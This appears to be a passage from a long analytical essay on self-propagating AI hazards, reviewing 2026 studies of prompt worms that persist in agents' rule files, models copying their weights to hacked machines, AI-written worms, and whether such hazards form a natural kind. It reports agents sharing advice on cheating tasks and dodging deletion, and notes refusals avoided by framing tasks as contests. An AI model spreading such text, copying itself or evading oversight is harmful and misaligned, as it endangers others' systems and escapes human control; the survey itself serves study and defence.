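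Morris II stopped spreading once an assistant no longer retrieved the infected message, as Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentWorm*. They found a way around this limit in the agents of 2026.

### AgentWorm

OpenClaw is a free program for running AI agents that work for long periods, use messaging apps and run commands on their owner's computer. Each agent reads its personality and working rules from text files whenever it starts, and it can edit these files. AgentWorm prompts an agent to save the worm's text among the agent's rules. The agent then follows that text after every restart, and in tests no agent removed it.

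Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials on an isolated network, using five models, three harmful instructions and three routes of infection (a web page, a downloadable add-on and a direct message). A trial succeeded only if the agent saved the text, carried out the harmful instruction after a restart and then passed the text on. The infected agent could make up to three attempts, each with up to eight turns of conversation.

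| Model | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts | Agent passed the text on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 89% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 55% |

The add-on was the most successful route, at 82 percent, compared with 55 percent for direct messages and 51 percent for web pages. When the researchers let the worm travel from agent to agent for up to five hops, chains averaged 4.8 hops with the add-on, 4.1 with the web page and 3.0 with direct messages. With the add-on or web page, an agent only has to point the next one to a fixed file, so every copy is exact. With direct messages, each agent writes the text out again, and the worm's instructions became vaguer and less commanding along the way.

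OpenClaw has a setting that stops the worm completely by running the agent's tools in a sandbox, a sealed-off space whose contents disappear when the session ends. This prevents the agent from saving the worm's text among its permanent rules. But none of the 82 public configuration files that Zhang and colleagues could read had the setting switched on. Public files may not be typical, but they give little reason to think many owners use the sandbox.

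### An R0 of 4.2

To project how the worm might spread among OpenClaw's 40,000 or so active installations, Zhang and colleagues assumed that each infected agent contacts five others in every "interaction cycle". They multiplied this by the success rate for Minimax-M2.5 and called the result R0:

5 × 0.84 = 4.2

This is the number of new infections per cycle, whereas R0 counts all the infections that one infection causes before it ends. The two are equal only if every infection lasts exactly one cycle. In the same projection, however, owners clean 5 percent of infected agents per cycle, so an infection lasts 20 cycles on average:

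R0 = 5 × 0.84 × 20 = 84

For Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, the same calculation gives 40 instead of 2. The paper also reports a ratio of between 21 and 32 that does allow for recovery. This ratio is lower because the researchers converted their figures to a continuous-time model, where new copies start spreading immediately, so each needs to cause fewer infections for the outbreak to grow equally fast.

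An R0 of 84 requires an infected agent to meet five new agents in every cycle. If it keeps talking to the same five, it can infect only those five, however long it stays infected. The same inputs can therefore give an R0 of about 5 or of 84, depending on whom the agents talk to. With random mixing, defenders would have to protect 76 percent of agents if R0 were 4.2, and almost 99 percent if it were 84.

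| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Success per contact | 40–84%, depending on the model | Measured on an isolated network |
| Contacts per cycle | 5 | Assumed |
| Infected agents cleaned per cycle | 5%, or 50% in a second scenario | Assumed |
| Pattern of contacts | Random, with the same number for every agent | Assumed |
| Vulnerable agents | 40,000 | OpenClaw's count of active installations, assuming default settings on all |

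With 5 percent cleaned per cycle, the projection ends with at least 95 percent of agents infected, whichever model they use. With 50 percent cleaned, it still ends with 37 to 58 percent infected. The paper says in one passage that Minimax agents would approach this level in about five cycles, and in another that they would take seven or eight. If the outbreak starts with one agent and each infected agent adds 4.2 more per cycle, the total after five cycles is at most 5.2⁵, or about 3,800, so seven or eight cycles is the better estimate. The paper doesn't state how long a cycle lasts, so neither estimate can be converted into hours or days.

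The success rate, which is the formula's measured input, has problems too. It can understate spread because a trial counted as a failure if the harmful instruction did not run, even if the agent passed the worm on. When the researchers blocked the commands that the harmful instructions needed, the success rate fell to zero, which would give an R0 of zero, but agents still passed the text on in 70 percent of trials. In other ways the success rate is probably too high. A "contact" could include 24 turns of conversation, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that in real channels, other messages would compete for the agent's attention and people might notice the odd requests.

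Newer models may also be harder to infect. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that hidden instructions succeeded in 2.9 to 3.8 percent of OpenAI's tests on three versions of GPT-5.6. These tests did not measure replication. But if a worm succeeded that rarely and AgentWorm's other assumptions held, each infected agent would still make 100 contacts (five per cycle for 20 cycles), and R0 would be 2.9 to 3.8. If owners cleaned half of the infected agents each cycle, infections would last two cycles on average and R0 would be below 0.4. So when a model resists most attacks, whether an outbreak grows can depend on how quickly owners clean infected agents.

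In an informal challenge described by Willison (2026), people sent 6,000 emails to an OpenClaw agent running Opus 4.6, trying to make it reveal a secret, and nobody succeeded. If the attempts were comparable and independent, the true success rate was probably below 3/6,000, or 0.05 percent. At that rate, R0 would be at most 0.05, even with 100 contacts. The agent's owner had told it never to reveal secrets, change its own files or run commands because of an email, so an agent with default settings might do worse.

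### Messages that change on the way

AgentWorm's direct messages became less effective as agents rewrote them. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to such messages over longer chains. Its "mind viruses" are beliefs or goals that agents adopt and then promote to others, such as a love of whales, the dominance of one country or the supremacy of AI over people. The researchers had a model rewrite the starting texts many times and kept the versions that spread best.

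In one experiment, an infected agent joined five others working on a software project. In another, agents met in pairs along a chain of up to ten hops, and between sessions each agent kept only what it had saved in files. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that a text that infects a new agent with probability p tends to spread exponentially when infected agents meet more than 1/p others. A text that succeeds one time in five therefore needs more than five meetings per infected agent. This count covers all the meetings an agent has while infected, and AgentWorm's figure of 4.2 lacks such a count.

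Many of the texts kept spreading while their content changed. One began as praise for American dominance and ended as advice about the computer system the agents were running on. Infections did not become rarer as the ideology faded. A defender searching for the original message would have missed the later versions. The selection process also produced texts with instructions to copy them word for word, which preserved more of the ideology.

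Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 all resisted the AI supremacy text, while Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 were susceptible. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune. Against AgentWorm, however, the most specific written warning lowered the attack's success rate across four models only from 65 to 37 percent. The two tests used different models and different kinds of attack. A mind virus has to persuade an agent to adopt a cause, and a warning tells the agent to distrust such appeals. AgentWorm's text looks like routine setup instructions, and once an agent has saved it, it has the same authority as the warning.

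### Personality self-replicators

A prompt worm takes over agents that other people have set up. Early in 2026, people concerned about AI risk began to discuss "personality self-replicators", agents that instead set up new copies of themselves. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another take up about 50 kilobytes. The rest of the software is free to download, and the model usually runs on the computers of a company that charges for its use. To replicate, an agent would need to rent a server, install OpenClaw, copy its files there and start the new agent. It would not need to copy the model's weights, which for a large model can take up a terabyte, 20 million times as much as the agent's own files.

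Current models can already do the technical steps. Money is a greater obstacle, but some hosting is free, and an agent might use its owner's payment details, find paid work or run scams. People who take the risk seriously expect evolution to make it worse, because text files are easy to change and agents whose changes help them last or spread would become more common. The likely harms are fraud, spam and wasted computing power, so computer viruses are a better comparison than an AI takeover.

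The most important reply is that such an agent cannot act without somebody else's model. An influenza virus similarly depends on its host's ribosomes, but no one can switch off the ribosomes in every infected person. A model provider that learned to recognize the copies could cut them all off at once, much as registering one domain stopped most copies of WannaCry. Hosting companies and payment services could also intervene.

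An agent might respond by switching to another provider, disguising its requests or using a model whose weights are public. Using a public model would put it beyond any provider's reach, but it would then need a much more powerful computer, and in early 2026 open models were still poor at long tasks. The reply is therefore strong for now, but it will weaken as open models improve and become cheaper to run.

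The evolutionary part of the argument is less certain, because most changes to a working agent may not help it and many lines of replicators die out. A line's survival depends on how many copies each agent starts before somebody shuts it down, and nobody has measured how often agents copy themselves or how long they last. If an agent started one copy every ten days and lasted a week on average, it would leave an average of 0.7 copies and the line would die out. If it lasted three weeks, it would leave 2.1 and the line could grow.

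### Personas that users passed on

In 2025, users reported that their chatbots had developed characters of their own, often preoccupied with consciousness. Some posted texts meant to bring out the same character in other people's chatbots. These personas were not self-propagating, because one person had to post each text and another had to try it. Unlike the people who unknowingly carried Stuxnet, these users spread the texts deliberately, as people do with chain letters.

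The evidence comes mostly from public posts, which are a good indication that people shared such texts but don't show how many chatbots changed as a result or how often the new persona led its user to post again. Similar personas also may not be copies of one another. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that texts they had evolved for quite different causes repeatedly developed the same themes, including consciousness, persistence, "resonance" and science-fiction role play. If models drift toward this style on their own, two users can encounter nearly the same persona without sharing any text. An experiment could distinguish copying from drift by giving some chatbots a shared text and others an unrelated text in a similar tone.

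### Outside the laboratory

As of late September 2026, no published report documented a prompt worm spreading outside a laboratory or simulation. That month OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, its automated system for finding weaknesses in models, had discovered self-replicating prompt injections in June. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that agents in simulated tasks copied the injections into emails, files and Slack messages. In each published example only one agent repeated the text, so OpenAI did not demonstrate a chain of infections. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) identifies the vulnerable models as GPT-5.5 and a version of GPT-5.4-mini. It adds that OpenAI had seen no such attacks in real incidents and is training future models to resist them.

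The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 cited OpenAI's disclosure in a more alarming story, *OpenAI自曝：AI模型或已在全网秘密植入自我复制提示词，训练已被迫叫停*. Its headline says that AI models may have secretly planted self-replicating prompts across the Internet, but the disclosure covers only simulated tasks and does not support that claim.

However, agents have left messages for one another on the open Internet. 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), retelling a Reuters investigation, describes more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, apparently OpenAI's, on a German programmers' wiki. The agents exchanged advice on cheating at their tasks and getting around restrictions. When administrators began deleting the pages in alphabetical order, agents made backups, and one directed the others to a page whose name began with "ZZZ". The agents copied text to preserve it, but the article does not report that reading a page made an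 agent pass the same text on, as reading a prompt worm would.

A small outbreak of a prompt worm could easily go unnoticed, because the worm would travel in messages and files between agents that already exchange them, and its wording might change at every step. The absence of reported outbreaks is therefore weaker evidence that none has occurred than it would be for a worm as conspicuous as Code Red.

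## AI systems that copy their own weights to new machines

A prompt worm can spread only among agents that other people run. An AI system that copied its own weights to another computer would take its model with it, so the copy could keep working after somebody shut the original down. It would need a way into the computer and enough computing power to run there. In three experiments published in 2026, AI systems got working models running on other machines without a person directing each step. The researchers had set up all of these systems to spread, so the experiments don't show whether a model would try it unasked.

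### Testing the steps separately

In 2023, researchers at the evaluation group now called METR gave the name "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) to an AI system's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to unfamiliar obstacles. The agents they tested could do only the easiest of twelve related tasks.

RepliBench (Black, Cooper Stickland et al., 2025), a set of 86 tests from the UK AI Security Institute, divides self-replication into four parts. An agent has to obtain resources such as money or computing power, get its weights out of the developer's systems, start the copy on another computer, and keep it running there for a long time. The researchers tested five leading models and concluded that none was a credible threat yet, though the models succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving fast. The Institute wanted early warning because the consequences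 of self-replication could range from a persistent spam bot to costly cyberattacks and might be hard to reverse.

One of the five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent in 15 of the 20 groups of tests. These scores overstate its reliability because a model passed a test if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds on average once in 15 attempts would pass about half the time. An agent would also have to complete the four parts in sequence. If it succeeded at each part half the time, independently of the others, it would complete all four once in 16 attempts on average.

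Also in 2025, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could replicate themselves. The systems already had access to the place where the copy would run, so they did not have to break in. In an earlier paper, the group had reported success rates of 50 and 90 percent for two models that started copies of themselves in a separate file system. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* calls this a fairly trivial ability. An ordinary script can copy files and start a program, but later experiments suggest that this step is much harder for a model on an unfamiliar machine.

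Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), of the research organization Palisade, report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that success on the Institute's replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. In May 2026 they published an experiment that combined hacking and self-replication in one task.

### Palisade's copies of copies

Each run used two simulated machines on a server with GPUs, the processors that run most large AI models. One machine held the agent, and the other ran a web application with a single security flaw. The researchers told the agent to break into the second machine, copy a model and its harness there, and start them. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

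| Model in charge | Model it copied | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |

The Qwen models are open-weight, so anyone can download their weights. Claude and GPT models run on their companies' servers and had no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them Qwen's files to install. In von Neumann's terms, Opus 4.6 was the copier, but the description it copied was another model's. It left a Qwen model on the target, and any further copies would have depended on what Qwen could do. The 81 percent therefore measures skill at breaking in and installing a model, not the success rate over successive generations of copies.

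AI systems have quickly become better at copying model weights to new machines. Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of runs, and Opus 4.5, released that November, succeeded in 16 percent. Air and colleagues also point out that Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 had to install a model of about 119 gigabytes, while Qwen3.6-27B had to install only a copy of itself, which is much smaller.

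To test whether a copy could make further copies, the researchers saved each machine the agent had copied itself to and used it, unchanged, as the attacker in a new run against a target with a different flaw. They did this twice with Qwen3.5-122B. Its success rate was 19 percent at the first hop, 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third.

The decline occurred even though the agents gained full control of the target more often at later hops, in 64 percent of runs at the first, 94 percent at the second and 96 percent at the third. Most of the failures came afterwards, when the agent had to start a helper, find the model's files, transfer them and get the model running. The weights should be the same at every hop, but each agent arranged the files and startup scripts in its own way, which may have made the next agent's work harder. The drop from 9 to 6 percent could also be chance,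 since the two rates are based on ten and six successes.

In most of these runs, the researchers' software started the agent on each new machine, which falls short of self-propagation. When a copy had to start its own successor, 2 of 32 runs succeeded with Qwen3.5-122B and 1 of 16 with Qwen3.6-35B. The most complete demonstration used Qwen3.6-27B and four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Given a single instruction on the Canadian machine, the model copied itself to the other three in succession in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human intervention. This is good evidence that such a chain can happen, but it gives little indication of how often one would, because the researchers had set up each machine to lead to the next and report only one such chain.

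### From attempts to successors

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a copy needs 1/p attempts on average to produce one successor. In the last column of the table, refusals count as failures.

| Hop | Success rate | Attempts per successor | With refusals counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 47 | 5.2 | 13.8 |
| 2 | 10 of 114 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| 3 | 6 of 94 | 15.7 | 70.2 |

The same model refused in 62 percent of runs at the first hop, none at the second and 78 percent at the third. Air and colleagues found that refusals were inconsistent and that describing the task as a contest or a safety test could avoid them. An attacker could also remove the model's safety training. The lower refusal rates are therefore the better guide to a deliberately released worm, though the higher rates may be closer for a model whose instructions were not chosen to prevent refusals.

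None of these percentages is an R0. As with AgentWorm, R0 also depends on how many attempts each copy makes before somebody removes it:

R0 = success per attempt × attempts per copy

If each copy made only one attempt, R0 would be 0.19, 0.09 or 0.06, depending on the hop, and a chain of three hops would succeed about once in 930 tries. At the third-hop success rate, 16 attempts per copy would give an R0 of 1.02, but a line starting from a single copy would still die out about 96 percent of the time. With 32 attempts per copy, R0 would be 2.04 and the chance of dying out would fall to about 18 percent.

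A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes in Palisade's tests. If failed attempts take as long, 16 attempts would take 8 to 16 hours. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, which is enough time for 240 attempts at one an hour. At the third-hop rate of one success in 16 attempts, those would produce 15 successors. A low success rate therefore gives little protection by itself, and keeping a copy running, the last of RepliBench's four parts, matters as much as making one.

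But the copy would also need 240 different machines to attack. Each must be within reach, have a flaw that the model can exploit and be able to run the model. Palisade gave its agents the address of a machine that met all three conditions, and did not test whether they could find one. Air and colleagues think finding such machines would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Attacking the same machine repeatedly would not help, because putting another copy on a machine that already has a working one does not spread the model any further.

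The success rate also depends on how weak the targets are. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compared such test environments to "soft jelly". Palisade's targets had no firewall for web traffic, no intrusion detection and no limit on repeated requests, and they stored passwords where real applications rarely keep them. If better defenses cut the rate of successful break-ins at the third hop from 96 to 10 percent and changed nothing else, overall success would fall to about 0.7 percent, and each successor would take about 150 attempts.

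Air and colleagues reply that models are getting better at breaking in, and that their experiment was mainly about what follows a break-in. Their data support the second point. If every break-in at the third hop had led to a working copy, the success rate would have been 96 percent instead of 6. A better harness might close much of that gap, because many failures came from transfers that timed out or agents that filled their context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once.

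### The Toronto worm

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm that used an open-weight model small enough to run on one GPU. Earlier evaluations had dismissed such models as too weak for the task. The researchers, based mainly at the University of Toronto, thought the models could make good decisions but lacked technical knowledge. They therefore built the worm around a harness that supplied relevant information at each step and recorded what the worm had discovered. They withheld the details to avoid helping criminals.

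Researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. On average, the worm identified 31.3 vulnerabilities per run, gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

The paper says that the worm exploited 73.8 percent "of the network" and replicated to 61.8 percent of it. The second figure is right, since 20.4 is 61.8 percent of 33. The first is not a share of the network:

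23.1 / 33 = 70.0%

23.1 / 31.3 = 73.8%

The paper's figure is the number of machines exploited for each vulnerability identified. Once the Toronto worm had control of a machine, it installed itself 88 percent of the time (20.4 out of 23.1), whereas Palisade's agents usually failed at this stage.

The difference is partly due to what each had to install. Only machines with a GPU received a copy of the model. On the rest, the worm installed its other software and sent its queries to an infected machine that had a copy, so not all of the 20.4 infected machines held the weights. This let the worm spread to devices far too weak to run a model, but it made them dependent on the GPU machines. Defenders who disconnected a GPU machine could disable every copy of the worm that relied on it, unless those copies could switch to another. As with the hubs of an uneven network, protecting a few GPU machines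 might do more to stop the worm than protecting many machines chosen at random.

The share of infected machines cannot be converted into an R0. Every infection except the first has exactly one parent, so if one starting copy leads to 20 new infections, the 21 copies have 20 successors among them, or 0.95 each. In any outbreak that starts from one copy, this average stays below 1 even if the worm infects the whole network, so it cannot show whether R0 is above 1. To estimate R0, researchers would need to know how many successors the early copies left while most of the network was still uninfected. Guan and his co-authors also deliberately gave the machines common vulnerabilities, and a smaller share of machines on a real network would be susceptible.

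The most important result for defenders is that the worm worked out how to exploit three vulnerabilities by reading their published security advisories, even though they became public in 2026, after the model's training had ended. One patch was enough to protect a machine against Code Red, but the Toronto worm has several routes in, and a patch closes only one. The advisory announcing the patch may also give the worm a new route into machines whose owners have not installed it. After Code Red, most owners went more than two weeks without installing the patch.

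### Fifteen television boxes

Palisade and the Toronto group both relied on GPUs, which few machines have. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether a worm could use cheap household devices instead. They work at Anthropic, which published the research on 12 October. They expect small models to be able to replicate on such devices within months, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days.

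In one of several separate tests, the researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) across 15 Android television boxes, Nolan reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026). Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the model alone. Together, the boxes ran it at only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). At that speed, an agent that had to write 100,000 tokens to plan and carry out one replication would need about three days. A second copy of the model would require another 15 boxes.

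The researchers had installed that model themselves. In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get a model of similar size running on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. This flexibility is an advantage over ordinary worms, which can run only on the systems their authors prepared them for. The Morris worm, for example, could run on only two kinds of computer.

To test the complete process, Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and planted a worm on one. Of the open-weight models they tested, only GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could direct the worm through every step. The worm reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. It installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, on them. As with Opus 4.6 in Palisade's experiment, a capable model distributed a weaker one. Small models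 could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

Anthropic had also removed some of the security steps, according to the Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the machines required no password, that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, and that the researchers had told the programs to spread. He wrote that "the experiment was engineered to succeed" and that it still had not demonstrated what the headline suggested.

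Kurtzer is right about the headline. No small model completed the process, and the prediction that one will by the end of 2026 assumes that small models keep improving at their past rate. The objection that the programs were instructed to spread is weaker, because a criminal would give the same instructions. The missing passwords matter less for these devices than for a company's servers, because ordinary malware can already enter many of the devices. 华尔街见闻 mentions a botnet called Kimwolf that infected more than two million devices, mostly cheap television boxes and routers. No one has yet tested whether a small model can get in, install itself and continue in one sequence.

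Zhou and Freeman also tested a form of the "adaptation" in ARA. When the 9-billion-parameter model got stuck setting up an unfamiliar device, the researchers started a fresh instance and gave it notes that earlier instances had written. The success rate rose from 45 percent in the first generation to between 61 and 84 percent in later ones, without any change to the weights. Advice from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did not help, apparently because the small model could not produce useful questions. However, the researchers passed the notes between successive attempts at a setup task, not between copies of a spreading worm. A worm would benefit from such notes only if lessons from one device applied to the next and its copies passed on few mistakes.

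A worm that doubled every three days would need about nine weeks to grow from one device to two million, whereas Slammer infected most of its hosts in ten minutes. Nine weeks is enough time for device makers and Internet providers to respond, and they would need to protect only enough devices to push R0 below 1. Britain has already banned weak default passwords on connected devices, which reduces the share of devices that are susceptible before any outbreak begins. Conficker is a reason for caution, since a million computers still had that worm six years after its release, and few people check a television box for malware.

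Two million boxes in groups of 15 could run about 133,000 copies of the model, but their total computing power would be modest. 华尔街见闻 puts their output at 80,000 tokens a second, equal to about 40 H100s, a common data-center GPU. At the measured speed of 0.39 tokens a second per copy, the total is only 52,000, or about 26 H100s. Such a network would be hard to shut down because it has no central point, but its owner could rent the same capacity for perhaps $100 an hour at the prices Palisade gives.

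### Large files and scarce hardware

The Slammer worm was 404 bytes long. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up almost 300 million times as much space, at about one byte per parameter. The table shows how long it takes to send models of different sizes over a fast business connection and a home connection with a typical upload speed. The largest has 5 trillion parameters, which Nolan says may be the size of some leading models.

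| Model | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 20 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 8 GB | 1 minute | 53 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 119 GB | 16 minutes | 13 hours |
| 5 trillion parameters | 5,000 GB | 11 hours | 23 days |

In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, security experts argue that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would attract attention. One of them, Watkins, says that a system as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could not currently replicate itself because it needs too many resources. These arguments are convincing for the largest models, since a copy would need a cluster of data-center GPUs and hours of transfer. *Personality self-replicators* also lists file size among the reasons such models are hard to steal.

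For smaller models, the objection depends on where the worm is. An Internet provider that looks for such traffic can easily notice a television box uploading gigabytes. But people at companies that work with AI move models between GPU servers every day, and a worm of this kind would target those servers. Some of Palisade's agents, most often Opus 4.6, also decided on their own to download the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The infected machine then sends very little to its victim, and the download looks like one that any engineer might make. A worm that always did this would not pass on changes to its weights, because every copy would begin with the original ones, just as von Neumann's automaton does not pass on damage that leaves its description intact. Defenders would also have a central point at which to stop the worm, since Hugging Face could remove the model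 or block the requests, although copies of the model might exist elsewhere.

Theft of computing power can be visible too. Administrators discovered the Morris worm because their machines slowed down, and a large model occupies much of a GPU's memory for as long as it runs. GPUs are expensive, so their owners have good reason to monitor their use. Air and colleagues list unusual GPU activity, network scanning and large transfers among the signs defenders could look for.

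Scarce hardware limits the spread even if nobody notices these signs. In an epidemic model, every machine that cannot run the worm is immune. Suppose that 10,000 servers on the Internet had both suitable GPUs and a flaw that the model could exploit. A copy that probed random addresses at Code Red's rate of 11 a second would find this many per hour:

11 × 3,600 × 10,000 / 2³² ≈ 0.09

Each copy would find one suitable server every 11 hours. If one attempt in three succeeded, as it did for Qwen3.6-27B, each copy would leave a successor about every 33 hours, and defenders who removed every copy within a day would keep R0 below 1. With Code Red, which had some 360,000 vulnerable computers to find, defenders had only 33 minutes to remove each copy. A model could search more cleverly than Code Red, for example by looking for GPU servers in the records of the machine it has taken over. The number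 of suitable machines will also grow as models shrink and more companies buy GPUs. Palisade's two smaller successful models already run on a single GPU that rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

### Worms that people write with AI

A worm that does not have to carry a model avoids all these limits. A person could use AI to find a flaw and write a small conventional worm, and Watkins considers attackers a more immediate worry than AI systems "roaming the internet". Halstead and Righetti, who work at GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, tried to estimate the damage from this kind of attack in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026).

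Halstead and Righetti focus on worms that destroy or encrypt data, like WannaCry and NotPetya. They argue that the hardest part of making one is obtaining an "elite exploit", a way into widely used software that needs no action by the user and gives the attacker extensive control. As evidence, they point out that both worms appeared within months of the leak of the National Security Agency's exploits. They also think that many people would release such worms if they had the means, because individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, when computers were easier to attack.

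Between July 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong records. The respondents compared a world in which AI stopped improving with one in which it enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. Their median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage during 2026 was roughly three times as high in the second world. Expected damage from all such worms that year was two to five times as high, reaching tens of billions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti's model, which counts only the first major attack, gave an increase of $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

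Each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents. They had read a draft of the report before answering, so their agreement with it about the size of the risk is not independent confirmation. They disagreed widely about how willing governments would be to release worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. The survey also does not estimate the danger from a model that copies its own weights, so the tens of billions are not an estimate of the expected cost of one.

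The median forecaster in the survey expected AI to reach the threshold in 2029, and the median expert expected it in 2031. Only a few months after the survey ended, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which can build sophisticated exploits from start to finish. Halstead and Righetti did not think Mythos met their condition, because Anthropic had not released a version without strong safeguards, but they could not rule out that an equally capable open-weight model without safeguards would meet it.

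*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) describes a model that comes close to this. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 can also build complete exploits by itself, and in the Anthropic team's simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. GLM-5.3 may still fall short, because these tests measured the model, while the survey's condition concerns what share of moderately skilled people could succeed with the model's help.

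Its release also tested one of the survey's questions in practice. Halstead and Righetti had asked about giving trusted defenders a four-month head start before a powerful model became freely available. The median respondent thought this would reduce the risk, but several doubted that four months was enough. Selected defenders had access to Mythos for about five months before Fasano and colleagues reported on GLM-5.3, and in that time they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Finding a flaw doesn't protect the affected computers until their owners install a patch, which many of WannaCry's victims had not done.

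## Do self-propagating hazards form a natural kind?

Halstead and Righetti judged the danger of AI-written worms partly by looking at WannaCry and NotPetya. That comparison is fairly safe because all of them are worms. It is riskier to use influenza or Code Red to predict how an AI system would spread by copying its own weights. Such a prediction would be easier to defend if self-propagating hazards were a natural kind, because people can study some members of a natural kind and expect the others to behave similarly.

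### What makes a kind natural

Philosophers associate natural kinds most often with projectibility. A term is projectible if we can legitimately infer something further from it. If a stone is an emerald, for example, we can infer that it is green, but not that it is oval. Khalidi (2015), in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, explains projectibility by contrasting gold with dirt. A chemist who measures the melting point of one sample of pure gold knows it for every other sample, but nobody can do the same with dirt, because sand, oil and soot have little in common except being unwanted. A kind is more useful if it supports many such inferences and they have few exceptions. The philosopher C. S. Peirce seemed to think that one important property beyond the defining ones was enough, while Ruth Millikan thinks a science needs several generalizations about the same kind.

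Philosophers also disagree about what makes a kind projectible. Essentialists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* explains, believe that each kind has an essence that all its members share and nothing else has. Richard Boyd instead thinks of a kind as a cluster of properties that usually occur together because of some causal mechanism, so a member may lack a few of them. His account works well in biology, where feedback often keeps organisms stable, but Khalidi objects that no such mechanism maintains the properties of gold.

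In Khalidi's account, a natural kind has a few core properties that cause many others. Gold atoms have 79 protons and a limited range of masses, and these properties give large samples of gold their density, color and melting point. In a diagram of causes and effects, a natural kind is a node with many arrows leading from it. He contrasts this with identical widgets that a factory makes on a billionaire's whim. The widgets share a size, a weight and a material, but nothing further follows from the combination, so they are not a natural kind.

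### The case for a kind

Boyd's account gives little support for treating self-propagating hazards as one natural kind. Copying keeps influenza viruses similar to one another, as it did copies of Slammer, so each hazard may be a kind by itself. Millikan calls such groups "copied kinds". But influenza and Slammer have no common ancestor, and no mechanism keeps them similar to each other. A few worms are related through a common source, as WannaCry and NotPetya are through the EternalBlue exploit.

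Khalidi's account is more favorable to counting self-propagating hazards as a natural kind. The core property would be that existing copies cause new ones, and three other properties follow from it in most of the seven cases. The cases are laboratory pathogens, the Morris worm, the fast worms of 2001 and 2003, the older computer viruses, Stuxnet, prompt worms and AI systems that copy their weights.

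- **Growth is multiplicative.** Each new copy adds to the rate at which further copies appear. The first version of Code Red was an exception because every copy searched the same addresses, so new copies added almost nothing.
- **Removing the source does not end the spread.** Switching off the MIT computer from which Morris released his worm would have achieved nothing by midnight. The exceptions are hazards whose copies all depend on something central, such as the domain that WannaCry checked.
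- **The supply of hosts limits the spread.** Slammer ran short of bandwidth before it ran short of hosts, however, and copies of the Morris worm kept piling up on machines that already had it. Mirror bacteria might grow in soil without any host.

These exceptions do not rule out a natural kind. Gold is one, even though it has its usual density only at standard temperature and pressure. Code Red's first version even supports the case, because it means that multiplicative growth is an effect of copying under certain conditions and not just part of the definition. Still, with only three generalizations that have known exceptions, we can infer much less from knowing that something is a self-propagating hazard than from knowing that it is gold.

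### Jade

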